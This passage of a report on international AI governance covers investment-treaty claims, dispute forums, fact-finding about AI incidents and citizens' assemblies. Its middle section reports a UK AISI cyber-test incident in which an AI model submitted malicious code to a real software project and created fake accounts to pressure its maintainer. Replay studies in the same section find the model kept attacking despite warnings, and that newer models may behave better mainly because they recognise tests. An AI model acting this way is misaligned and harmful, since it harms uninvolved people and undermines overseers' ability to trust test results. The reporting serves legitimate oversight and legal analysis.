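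Governments can defend against both kinds of claim by showing that they acted in good faith, without discrimination, and in proportion to a real public need. Some treaties also have exceptions for national security. Peru would have a good defence if it had evidence that the system rejected applicants because of their ethnicity. Its defence would be weak if the ban exempted a Peruvian bank's AI system.

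### The Philip Morris cases

The tobacco company Philip Morris brought two such claims against public health rules. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and had limited each brand to one version, which forced the company to withdraw several products. In 2010 Philip Morris companies sued Uruguay under its treaty with Switzerland, alleging expropriation and unfair treatment.

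Uruguay won in July 2016. The tribunal held that the rules were a valid use of the state's power to protect public health and left the business with most of its value. Uruguay had never promised to leave the rules on cigarettes unchanged. It also did not have to prove that each measure would reduce smoking, as long as the measure was reasonable when adopted. One of the three arbitrators dissented in part and considered the one-version rule unfair.

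This is encouraging for governments that want to regulate AI, but Uruguay had unusually strong evidence. It could rely on decades of medical research and an international tobacco treaty, and the World Health Organization sent the tribunal a brief in support. A government that banned an AI companion app for teenagers would have much less to rely on. Another tribunal could also disagree, because investment awards do not bind later tribunals.

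Australia announced in April 2010 that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packets. In February 2011 Philip Morris's Hong Kong company bought the Australian business, then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, without ruling on the packaging rule itself, because the company had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. An AI company that reorganised after a government had announced a ban would risk the same outcome. But a company that set up subsidiaries in countries with suitable treaties before any dispute was foreseeable would probably be entitled to use those treaties.

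### No known challenge to an AI law

No investor is publicly known to have brought a treaty case against an AI law. Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 technology disputes since 2003, most about matters such as cancelled contracts, licences or criminal investigations. They expect many more disputes as governments regulate the industry. Two of the three authors work for Cooley, a law firm that could earn fees from such claims, but their reasoning is plausible.

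The disputes closest to AI governance concern national security. Huawei is reportedly claiming more than $625 million from Sweden for excluding it from 5G networks. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, has threatened a claim against Canada over a government order, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, has threatened to claim $8 billion from the Netherlands over the Dutch government's intervention in the company. An AI developer that lost access to a market on security grounds could make similar arguments.

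### Whether the threat of claims deters regulation

Critics worry more about laws that governments never pass than about the awards. In *ISDS vs. the Climate*, a report for campaign groups, Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe (2026) argue that the threat of a claim alone can make a government weaken, withdraw or stop enforcing a rule. Schaugg adds that an expensive case can delay a policy even if the state eventually wins. Leaving a treaty may not help quickly. Several European countries have left the Energy Charter Treaty, but investors can still bring claims under it for 20 years after a state withdraws.

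The tobacco cases support this argument even though Philip Morris lost both. In 2013 New Zealand said it would wait for the result of the legal challenges to Australia's law before requiring plain packaging, and its parliament did not pass its own law until 2016. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay Uruguay's legal costs. Australia spent about A$24 million on its defence and recovered only half.

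The reply is that governments regulate anyway and usually keep the power to do so. The EU, Italy and South Korea have all passed general AI laws despite having signed many investment treaties. Lightfoot and colleagues also point out that technology companies generally prefer to settle and may not want to sue a government in a market they need. Uber threatened Colombia with a claim in December 2019, after an order against its ride-hailing business. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber never filed the claim. Critics could credit the threat, but the court may have had good reasons unrelated to it.

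The effect is hard to measure because ministers seldom announce that they have dropped a law for fear of being sued. The threat probably matters most to a poorer country that is unsure of its case. A tribunal ordered Italy to pay €190 million over a ban on offshore drilling. A committee later annulled the award on procedural grounds, but few small countries could have waited calmly for that result. A $500 million claim by an AI company would be a serious budget problem for Uruguay but only a nuisance to the EU.

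### UN work on a standing investment court

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has been working on reforms to investor-state dispute settlement since 2017. Its most ambitious idea is to replace arbitrators appointed for each case with a permanent tribunal and a separate appeals tribunal. Under the draft statute in UNCITRAL's *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2025), member states would elect the judges, so a company would no longer choose one of the people deciding its case. An appeals tribunal could also make rulings more consistent, which would help a government work out whether its AI law was safe from investors' claims.

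Governments are still a long way from agreement. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that delegations discussed the drafts in March without committing to create or join the tribunals. They had not settled which disputes the tribunals would hear, the grounds for appeal or how to choose the judges. They generally favoured funding the tribunals mainly through fees from the parties, but some worried about the cost to poorer countries. Because the UN was short of cash, the first day's meetings had no interpreters.

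UNCITRAL made more progress on smaller reforms in July 2026. It announced that it had adopted additional rules for investment cases and finished the statute of an advisory centre. The statute now goes to the General Assembly. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from a Russian research centre, explains that the advisory centre would provide training and assistance, including in individual cases, mainly to developing countries. Bangkok and Rabat are still competing to host it.

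Delegates discussed the two tribunals again in Viet Nam in September. The plan is to complete the reform in 2027, according to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*, but IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* predicts that today's arbitration will remain the default unless the talks speed up.

Even a successful court would leave much of what critics object to unchanged. Its judges would apply the same vague promises of fair treatment, and governments would still face large claims. The advisory centre may be more useful than the court to a small country with a new AI law.

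### Contract disputes at WIPO

Companies can take disputes with each other to the Arbitration and Mediation Center of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. They usually agree to this in their contract, but they can also agree after a dispute begins. Courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention. The center also offers expedited arbitration, normally with a single arbitrator and shorter deadlines.

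WIPO describes a dispute over unpaid bills between an American healthcare company and a European supplier of AI-powered medical technology. Their contracts called for mediation, then expedited arbitration if that failed. WIPO proposed several mediators, and the companies chose one together. After several online meetings, the companies began to negotiate directly and settled the whole dispute in just over a month. In another case, an AI music company accused an online service of reverse-engineering its technology. WIPO invited the two sides to mediate and helped them communicate, and within two weeks they agreed to remove the infringing content.

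The music case somewhat resembles the distillation dispute, and OpenAI could likewise invite a Chinese developer to mediate, but the developer could decline. WIPO's examples come from its own website and omit the companies' names, so they show that the procedure can work quickly but not how often it does.

### Three procedures for affected people

A person harmed by an AI product usually has no contract that provides for arbitration. Three other procedures accept complaints from individuals, and none requires a lawyer.

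| | OECD National Contact Points | EU out-of-court bodies | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including unions and campaign groups | People in the EU who posted or reported the content | Users of Meta's social networks who have first appealed to Meta |
| Against whom | Multinational companies based or operating in about 50 countries | Online platforms | Meta |
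| Cost to the person | Free | Free or a nominal fee | Free |
| Target time | About a year | 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | 90 days after the board takes the case |
| Is the result binding? | No | No | Yes for the post, no for advice on policy |

**OECD National Contact Points.** Governments that adopt the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must each set up a contact point to handle complaints. The contact point decides whether a complaint merits further examination, offers mediation if so, and then publishes a statement. Since 2023 the guidelines have expressly covered the development, sale and use of technology. A Malaysian woman could therefore complain to the American contact point about xAI, although Malaysia has not adopted the guidelines. China has not adopted them either, so there is no Chinese contact point to hear a complaint about a Chinese company.

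Contact points have received several hundred complaints since 2000, typically a few dozen a year, but they have rarely obtained much for the people affected. In 2015 the campaign network OECD Watch examined 250 complaints from individuals, communities and campaign groups, and found that only 1% had directly improved the victims' conditions. A company can refuse to take part, and the usual penalty is a critical public statement.

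No national contact point under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises is known to have resolved a complaint about harm from a generative AI system. A 2013 complaint about surveillance software shows what the process might achieve. Privacy International and other groups alleged to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied the software to Bahrain. The contact point could not establish whether it had, but found that the company's human rights policies fell short of the guidelines.

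Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a person who disagrees with a platform's decision to remove content or leave it up can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. The person chooses the body, which reviews the post and the platform's reasons. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision, and the person can still go to court.

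The European Commission has reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The bodies mostly publish totals, so it is hard to tell how many disputes involve AI. A woman in France who found a fake nude of herself on X could use the procedure if she had reported the image and X had refused to remove it. She probably could not use it to complain about what a chatbot told her in a private conversation, because the procedure covers platforms that spread users' content to the public.

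Meta created the Oversight Board and funds it through a trust, but the board's members decide cases independently. The board chooses which appeals to hear, and a small panel examines each one against Meta's rules and human rights standards. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to any recommendations, though it can reject them.

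Meta's Oversight Board takes very few cases. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions, overturning Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. That rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall, because the board picks difficult cases and Meta often corrects an obvious mistake once the board notices it.

In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on AI-generated nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had already removed the American image. A user had reported the Indian one on Instagram, but Meta's system closed both the report and the user's appeal without human review, and Meta removed the image only after the board became involved. The board held that both images should be removed and recommended that Meta describe such images as "non-consensual" instead of "derogatory". It also found that Meta had added only the American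 image to a database for automatically removing copies, because the press had reported on that image. Most victims of fake nudes aren't famous, so the press is unlikely to report on images of them.

### People and companies without a forum

The people with the fewest options live outside the EU and suffer harm on a service that Meta does not own. The Malaysian woman whose fake image is circulating on X cannot use the EU bodies or the Oversight Board. She can complain to X, to the police or regulator at home, or to the American contact point. If the image generator came from a Chinese company that did no business in any country that follows the OECD guidelines, she could not use the contact point either.

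People harmed by an AI decision often have no better remedy than people harmed by a post. The EU bodies and the Oversight Board cannot help when a foreign company's system wrongly refuses someone a loan or identifies them as a criminal. Some UN human rights committees hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted the procedure. Local residents cannot become parties to an investor-state case about a law that protects them. They can ask to submit a written brief, but the tribunal can refuse.

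Some companies have no international forum either. A Peruvian lender that lost its business under the same ban as the Japanese company could sue only in Peru's courts, because investment treaties protect only foreign investors. A foreign chatbot company with no local presence might have to ask its own government to raise the matter at the WTO.

National courts can fill part of the gap if they are willing to hear cases against foreign companies. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a claim that Facebook's algorithms had spread hatred and violence during the war in neighbouring Ethiopia. One of the claimants is the son of an Ethiopian professor who was murdered after hostile posts about him appeared on Facebook. The ruling came more than two years after the claimants filed the case, and it did not decide the claim itself.

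## Establishing what an AI system did

A forum has to find the facts before it can apply a rule. In an AI case, it would usually face four separate factual questions, and it might get good evidence on one and almost none on another.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who holds it | What can block access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Logs of its outputs, commands and results; the exact model version; records from the computers it reached | Operator, developer, victim | Users' privacy, trade secrets, deleted logs |
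| Who operated it? | Account and payment records, the instructions it received, its permissions | Operator, developer, cloud company | Privacy law, false names, secret intelligence sources |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Test results, incident reports and staff warnings from before the event | Developer, government testers | Trade secrets, lawyers' confidentiality, classified tests |
| Would it happen again? | Replays of the incident, tests of the current version and its safeguards | Developer, sometimes outside testers | The developer's refusal to give access, the danger of releasing the model |

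Not every case needs all four answers. A state seeking compensation for an attack needs the first three, whereas Malaysia's regulator mainly needed the fourth when it decided whether to unblock Grok. The operator and the developer usually hold the best evidence, and either may be the defendant.

### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a British government department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents that were supposed to break into a simulated network had acted against real people and organisations.

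In the most serious case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI reviewed 122 runs of the test and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's October findings, reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

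AISI could reconstruct this because it had run the test and kept the transcripts. It also had the model's full chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Developers often show ordinary customers only a summary of these notes. The maintainer had only a suspicious contribution and some strangers' recommendations, and probably nothing to suggest that a British government test was behind them.

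Logs are useful only if someone searches them properly. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts. If a company assures a forum that there were "no other incidents", the forum should therefore ask what the company searched and how.

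It should also act before anyone deletes the logs. The ICJ can issue an interim order to preserve evidence, as it did against Myanmar in January 2020 in the case about the alleged genocide of the Rohingya.

The exact version of an AI system matters as much as its log. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, the related model for general release. An expert who tried to reproduce the attack with Fable 5 would be testing a different system and might wrongly conclude that the attack could not have happened.

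### Several organisations behind one agent

Anthropic trained the model, and AISI gave the agents their task. AISI also deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's assessment, adds that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the test network. Anthropic said this made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to succeed within the rules.

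If the attack had done damage, each organisation could have pointed to the other's part in it. To divide responsibility, a forum would need the instructions, the permission settings and the agreement between the organisations. A claim against the United Kingdom would be simpler, because AISI is a government body.

AISI also identified itself as the operator, which a criminal or a hostile government would not do. If the operator hid its identity, the developer might have the account records, a cloud company in another country might have the network records, and both might need a court's permission to release them. An intelligence service might know who was responsible but refuse to explain how it knew. If the operator had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have no logs.

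### What the developer and operator could have known

To decide whether a harm was foreseeable, a forum has to work out what a developer or government knew, or should have known, before the harm occurred, and ignore what anyone learned afterwards.

Anthropic's own tests gave limited warning. In its safety document for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. But when AISI later simulated situations like the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may be because Opus 4.8 usually ran out of working memory before the end of the test. In a dispute, a company in Anthropic's position could say that its tests had shown nothing unusual, and the other side would ask why it had not run a more revealing test like AISI's.

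Earlier incidents are often better evidence. OpenAI disclosed a comparable incident on 21 July, a week before AISI detected its own, so a forum would want the start date of every AISI run. AISI would find it harder to defend a run that it started after the disclosure. The fourth Anthropic incident dated from January, but the company did not find it until August. In July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it did not know about it, but its records contained the evidence, and a judge might decide that it should have looked.

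### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the full report of AISI's investigation, tried to find out why the model attacked a real person. During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the test. The researchers replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access:

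1. They took the transcript up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They produced a summary of the work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks, and replaced misleading words such as "persona".
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses of the internet. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 times in all.
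5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the rules and would do harm. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. These figures include runs in which the model only prepared the next step.

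A forum should therefore be wary of treating a model as a witness. Mythos 5's answers under questioning were a poor guide to its behaviour while working. The wording of the question also matters. When researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison gave answers that conflicted with their behaviour. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear conflict in just three.

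Different starting points probably explain much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's replays and AISI's, which began with the malicious code ready to submit. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic started from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% once the company had edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When Anthropic started from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Together, the results suggest that a warning works much better before the model has started on a plan, an effect Anthropic calls "momentum".

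Neither set of replays can establish what the model "believed" in July. In August, AISI said it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues now suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. All of the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the same conclusion. This is good evidence of a bias, but the researchers don't know enough about Mythos 5's training to explain its cause. They also depend on the model's working notes, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

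In litigation, the other side would also object to the tools. AISI used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to simulate the environment and classify the results. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate responses in its longer replays, and relied on AI classifiers that it could not fully check by hand. A forum could reduce these concerns by having people check a random sample of the results, or repeating the analysis with another company's model.

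### Test results and future behaviour

Fixing one model does not stop others from behaving the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident, and six tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs. UK AISI had tested that model before its public release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of such attacks than for two earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its working notes that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

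Anthropic's newer models did much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also wrote much more often in their working notes that the scenario might be a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models are safer or just better at recognising a test. The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measure, such awareness influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises the company for barely estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour.

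Different tests can also produce very different numbers. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, while AISI's figure for attempted delivery was 0.3%. Both figures may be right, because the scenarios and the definitions of harm differ. But in a dispute over whether Mythos 5.1 was safe to readmit to a market, each party could cite the figure that supported its case. The forum would probably do better to readmit the model on condition that someone monitors its real use than to choose between the figures.

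### Confidential and classified evidence

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The published report withholds the maintainer's identity and the test network's code name. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

The terms of such reviews vary widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR has broader access for its investigation of Anthropic's four other incidents. Anthropic has promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents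 and has allowed employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. But all of this access depends on Anthropic's consent, and the company kept a later Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

A forum can usually protect trade secrets and still use the evidence. WTO panels have restricted sensitive business information to approved people, and arbitrators can do the same. Experts can also test a model on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

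Military secrets are harder to obtain, and the ICJ has been cautious about demanding them. In the Corfu Channel case, it asked Britain for naval orders concerning the warships. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the court did not order the full text. WTO members can also withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

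An AI treaty could provide that if a government refuses to share evidence without explaining why, the refusal counts against it. WTO panels can already count it against a government when it withholds ordinary commercial information, as the Appellate Body confirmed in 1999 in a case about Canadian aircraft subsidies. But for military AI, this rule could make an innocent government choose between losing the case and revealing a real secret. It would be fairer to let an expert whom both sides trust read the material in private and answer a few agreed questions.

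### Where forums get their experts

Few judges, trade panellists or members of a citizens' assembly could interpret a long agent transcript without help. International forums can obtain that help in several ways.

In the simplest arrangement, each side brings its own experts and questions the other's. When Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling at the ICJ, Japan's own expert conceded under questioning that its scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated the number of whales to kill. The court relied on such gaps when it ruled against Japan in 2014. But the method works only if both sides can see the evidence. An expert for the injured state could say little about a model that only the developer's experts had tested.

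A court can also appoint its own experts. The ICJ appointed four in 2020 to help assess what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the Armed Activities case, despite Uganda's objection that they would be doing Congo's job of proving its claim. One estimated that the conflict had caused nearly five million additional deaths. The judges found this of little help in deciding how many deaths were Uganda's responsibility, and settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000. They relied much more on the expert on natural resources, and awarded $60 million for that part of the claim. Experts on an AI attack might similarly produce a sound estimate of the total damage without being able to say how much of it a government could have prevented.

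WTO panels choose scientific experts after consulting the parties. The experts usually answer written questions individually, then meet the panel and both sides, and the panel decides how much weight to give their answers. The parties can also dispute the experts' independence. In a 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body criticised a panel for consulting two scientists who had helped prepare the international safety assessments that the EU was contesting. Similar objections would be common in AI cases, because many of the best-qualified people have worked for the large developers or tested models under contract with them.

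Under the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, India and Pakistan can send certain technical questions about dams and rivers to a neutral engineer, whose answer is binding. In 2007 the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte approved most of India's design for the Baglihar dam but required a slightly lower dam and less water storage. The procedure worked less well for two later projects, when India wanted a neutral expert and Pakistan wanted arbitrators. In 2022 the World Bank started both procedures. India suspended its participation in the treaty in 2025. An AI treaty could reduce arguments over who decides by listing the expert's questions in advance, for example which model version produced an output or whether a training run exceeded a limit. Judges should probably still decide questions of foreseeability, since those also depend on how much care the law requires.

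A standing inspectorate has staff, laboratories and procedures before a dispute begins. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also shows why it helps to separate what happened from who did it. Its fact-finding mission in Syria, set up in 2014, could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2018, over Russia's opposition, member states gave the organisation power to identify those responsible. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.

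No international inspectorate exists for AI. One would be most useful in the first days after an incident, when logs are still available and a court has not yet chosen its experts. It would need someone to authorise its inspections.

### The UN scientific panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

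The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and its mandate excludes military uses. Its main product is an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The first was due in July 2026, for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

The panel's mandate does not allow it to investigate particular disputes. The panel cannot demand a company's logs, and no state can ask it to rule on who caused an incident. The General Assembly could give the panel such a role, but governments might then fight over every appointment, and companies might become less willing to share research with its members.

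Its reports could still help a court decide whether a harm was foreseeable, because each one will be a dated record of what scientists knew about AI's risks. If a report had warned that agents sometimes attack outsiders during security tests, and a government let a company run such a test on the open internet a year later, that government could hardly argue that an attack on outsiders was unforeseeable.

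## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what they have achieved

Experts can establish what an AI system did, but they have no special authority to say whether a society should accept it. Some governments put such questions to citizens' assemblies. DemNext, a nonprofit that promotes such assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to biodiversity. Few have dealt with AI, and none of those is known to have changed a national law.

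### How an assembly works

In early 2024 Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, and it convened 60 Belgians to discuss AI. The official report, Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the whole process, which is fairly typical:

1. A government or another body commissions the assembly and pays for it. In Belgium this was the foreign ministry, which worked with consultancies that specialise in such events.
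2. The commissioner usually sets the question. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, as the ministry is called, chose AI as the theme. It asked the panel how AI should develop in Europe, what the risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years.
3. The organisers hold a lottery in two stages. They invite people at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer, using quotas so that the group resembles the population.
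4. The members learn about the subject. The Belgians watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications and put their own questions to experts.
5. They deliberate in small groups with facilitators, then report to the full assembly. The Belgian groups took turns on themes that the members had picked, such as work, climate and defence.
6. They draft their conclusions and vote. The Belgians voted separately on nine "key messages" and approved them all almost unanimously. Their report also gives the reasons of the few who objected or abstained.
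7. The commissioner responds. Belgian and EU officials, companies and campaign groups commented on the results at a ceremony in May 2024. A stronger arrangement would oblige the government to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

The Belgian panel met for three weekends. Each member received €320, and the organisers provided meals, childcare and, for those who lived far away, a hotel. Only three of the 60 dropped out.

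### The lottery in numbers

The Belgian organisers drew 16,200 names from a commercial database of about three million residents, roughly a quarter of the population, and sent each person a letter. Poorer people volunteer less often, so half the letters went to people in less favourable circumstances. A third went to people aged 16 to 24, because the organisers wanted more young members than a proportional draw would give.

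Of those invited, 1,170 people volunteered. That was 7.2%, or nearly 20 for each seat. The organisers then drew 60 of them to fit the quotas:

| Group | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 34% | 38% |
| Living in Brussels | 11% | 7% |
| Did not finish secondary school | 22% | 17% |
| Higher education | 41% | 47% |

Even after the organisers sent extra letters, the panel had slightly too few people with little schooling. It may also have differed from the public in ways nobody measured. About 93% of the people invited did not volunteer, and the organisers had no quota for opinions about AI. If people who found the subject frightening or dull were less likely to volunteer, the organisers could not correct for it.

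A Swiss assembly in November 2025 shows more clearly how volunteers differ from other people. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, asking them to fill in a survey about AI and to say whether they would attend for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the groups at each stage:

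| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Became members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From Vaud, the canton where the assembly met | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The second lottery more than corrected the overrepresentation of graduates, but only partly corrected the underrepresentation of people on the political right. The true gaps are probably larger, because the 734 people in the first column were only a tenth of those invited. The organisers could quite easily have added a quota for views on AI, since they had already asked about them in the survey.

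### What counts as an assembly

Organisers use words such as "panel", "forum" and "assembly" loosely. The members of a citizens' assembly write joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a larger random sample, let people discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then ask the same survey questions again. They report the results as percentages rather than an agreed text. A consultation is open to anyone, so the participants may not resemble the population.

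A citizens' assembly is a poor way to measure what a country thinks because it is so small. Even a perfectly random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a sample of 1,500. Assemblies are better at finding proposals that very different people can accept, and at recording their reasons.

| Process | Type | Participants | Main results | What followed |
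|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, October 2023 | Deliberative poll | About 1,500 people in four countries | Chatbots may seem human if users know what they are | Meta published the results, which did not bind it |
| Taiwan's forum on online information, March 2024 | Close to a deliberative poll | About 450 | Platforms should check who pays for advertisements | Parliament passed such a rule in July 2024 |
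| Belgium's panel on AI, February to April 2024 | Citizens' assembly | 60 | Nine messages, including a call for global agreements | Officials commented at a ceremony |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | Citizens' assembly | 40 | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office | No known official response |
| Snohomish County, Washington State, spring 2026 | Citizens' assembly | 29 to 40 | 35 recommendations on the county's own use of AI | The county council recognised the work |
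| Engaged California, 2026 | Consultation | Any resident | AI companies should answer for harm they cause | The governor's office says it will help guide policy |

### What the participants asked for

The Belgian panel came closest to addressing international disputes. Its members wanted global agreements on the ethics of AI (including its use in war), its effects on the climate, and access for poorer people. They suggested that willing countries begin without the others, as some did with the treaty against landmines. On weapons, they held that humans must bear the final responsibility, but they could accept a machine making a decision if people controlled its data and instructions. The 60 members had no background in the subject and reached this fairly specific position in three weekends, while diplomats in Geneva have argued about much the same point for years.

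The Belgian members also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke its rules. But EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel came too late to influence it. According to an announcement on the website of the Press Club in Brussels, the Act did not sufficiently address some of the members' concerns, notably deepfakes and the environment.

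The Swiss proposals were mostly domestic. They included a tax on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. This fits the survey conducted before the assembly, in which 31% of respondents said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI and only 7% chose international organisations. A university organised the assembly, so no government had promised to respond to it.

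Snohomish County asked a much narrower question, about how its own departments should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, organisers selected 40 residents, who approved 35 of more than 50 proposals over three weekends. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, counts only 29 participants. If both figures are right, more than a quarter of those selected did not take part or left early, which would have undone some of the lottery's balancing. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. It isn't clear whether the county has adopted any of the proposals but, unlike a Swiss university, it could carry out many of them itself.

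Taiwan has the best claim to a concrete result. Scammers were using deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements, so the digital ministry texted random phone numbers to recruit people for a day of online discussion. Four months later, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. The law might have passed anyway, since few voters would oppose action against fraud, but the discussion gave ministers evidence that the public did not regard the rule as censorship.

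Meta's forum brought together people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on an online platform developed at Stanford University. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the platform there and in a Canadian project on foreign policy shifted participants' opinions and increased their trust in democratic processes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results.

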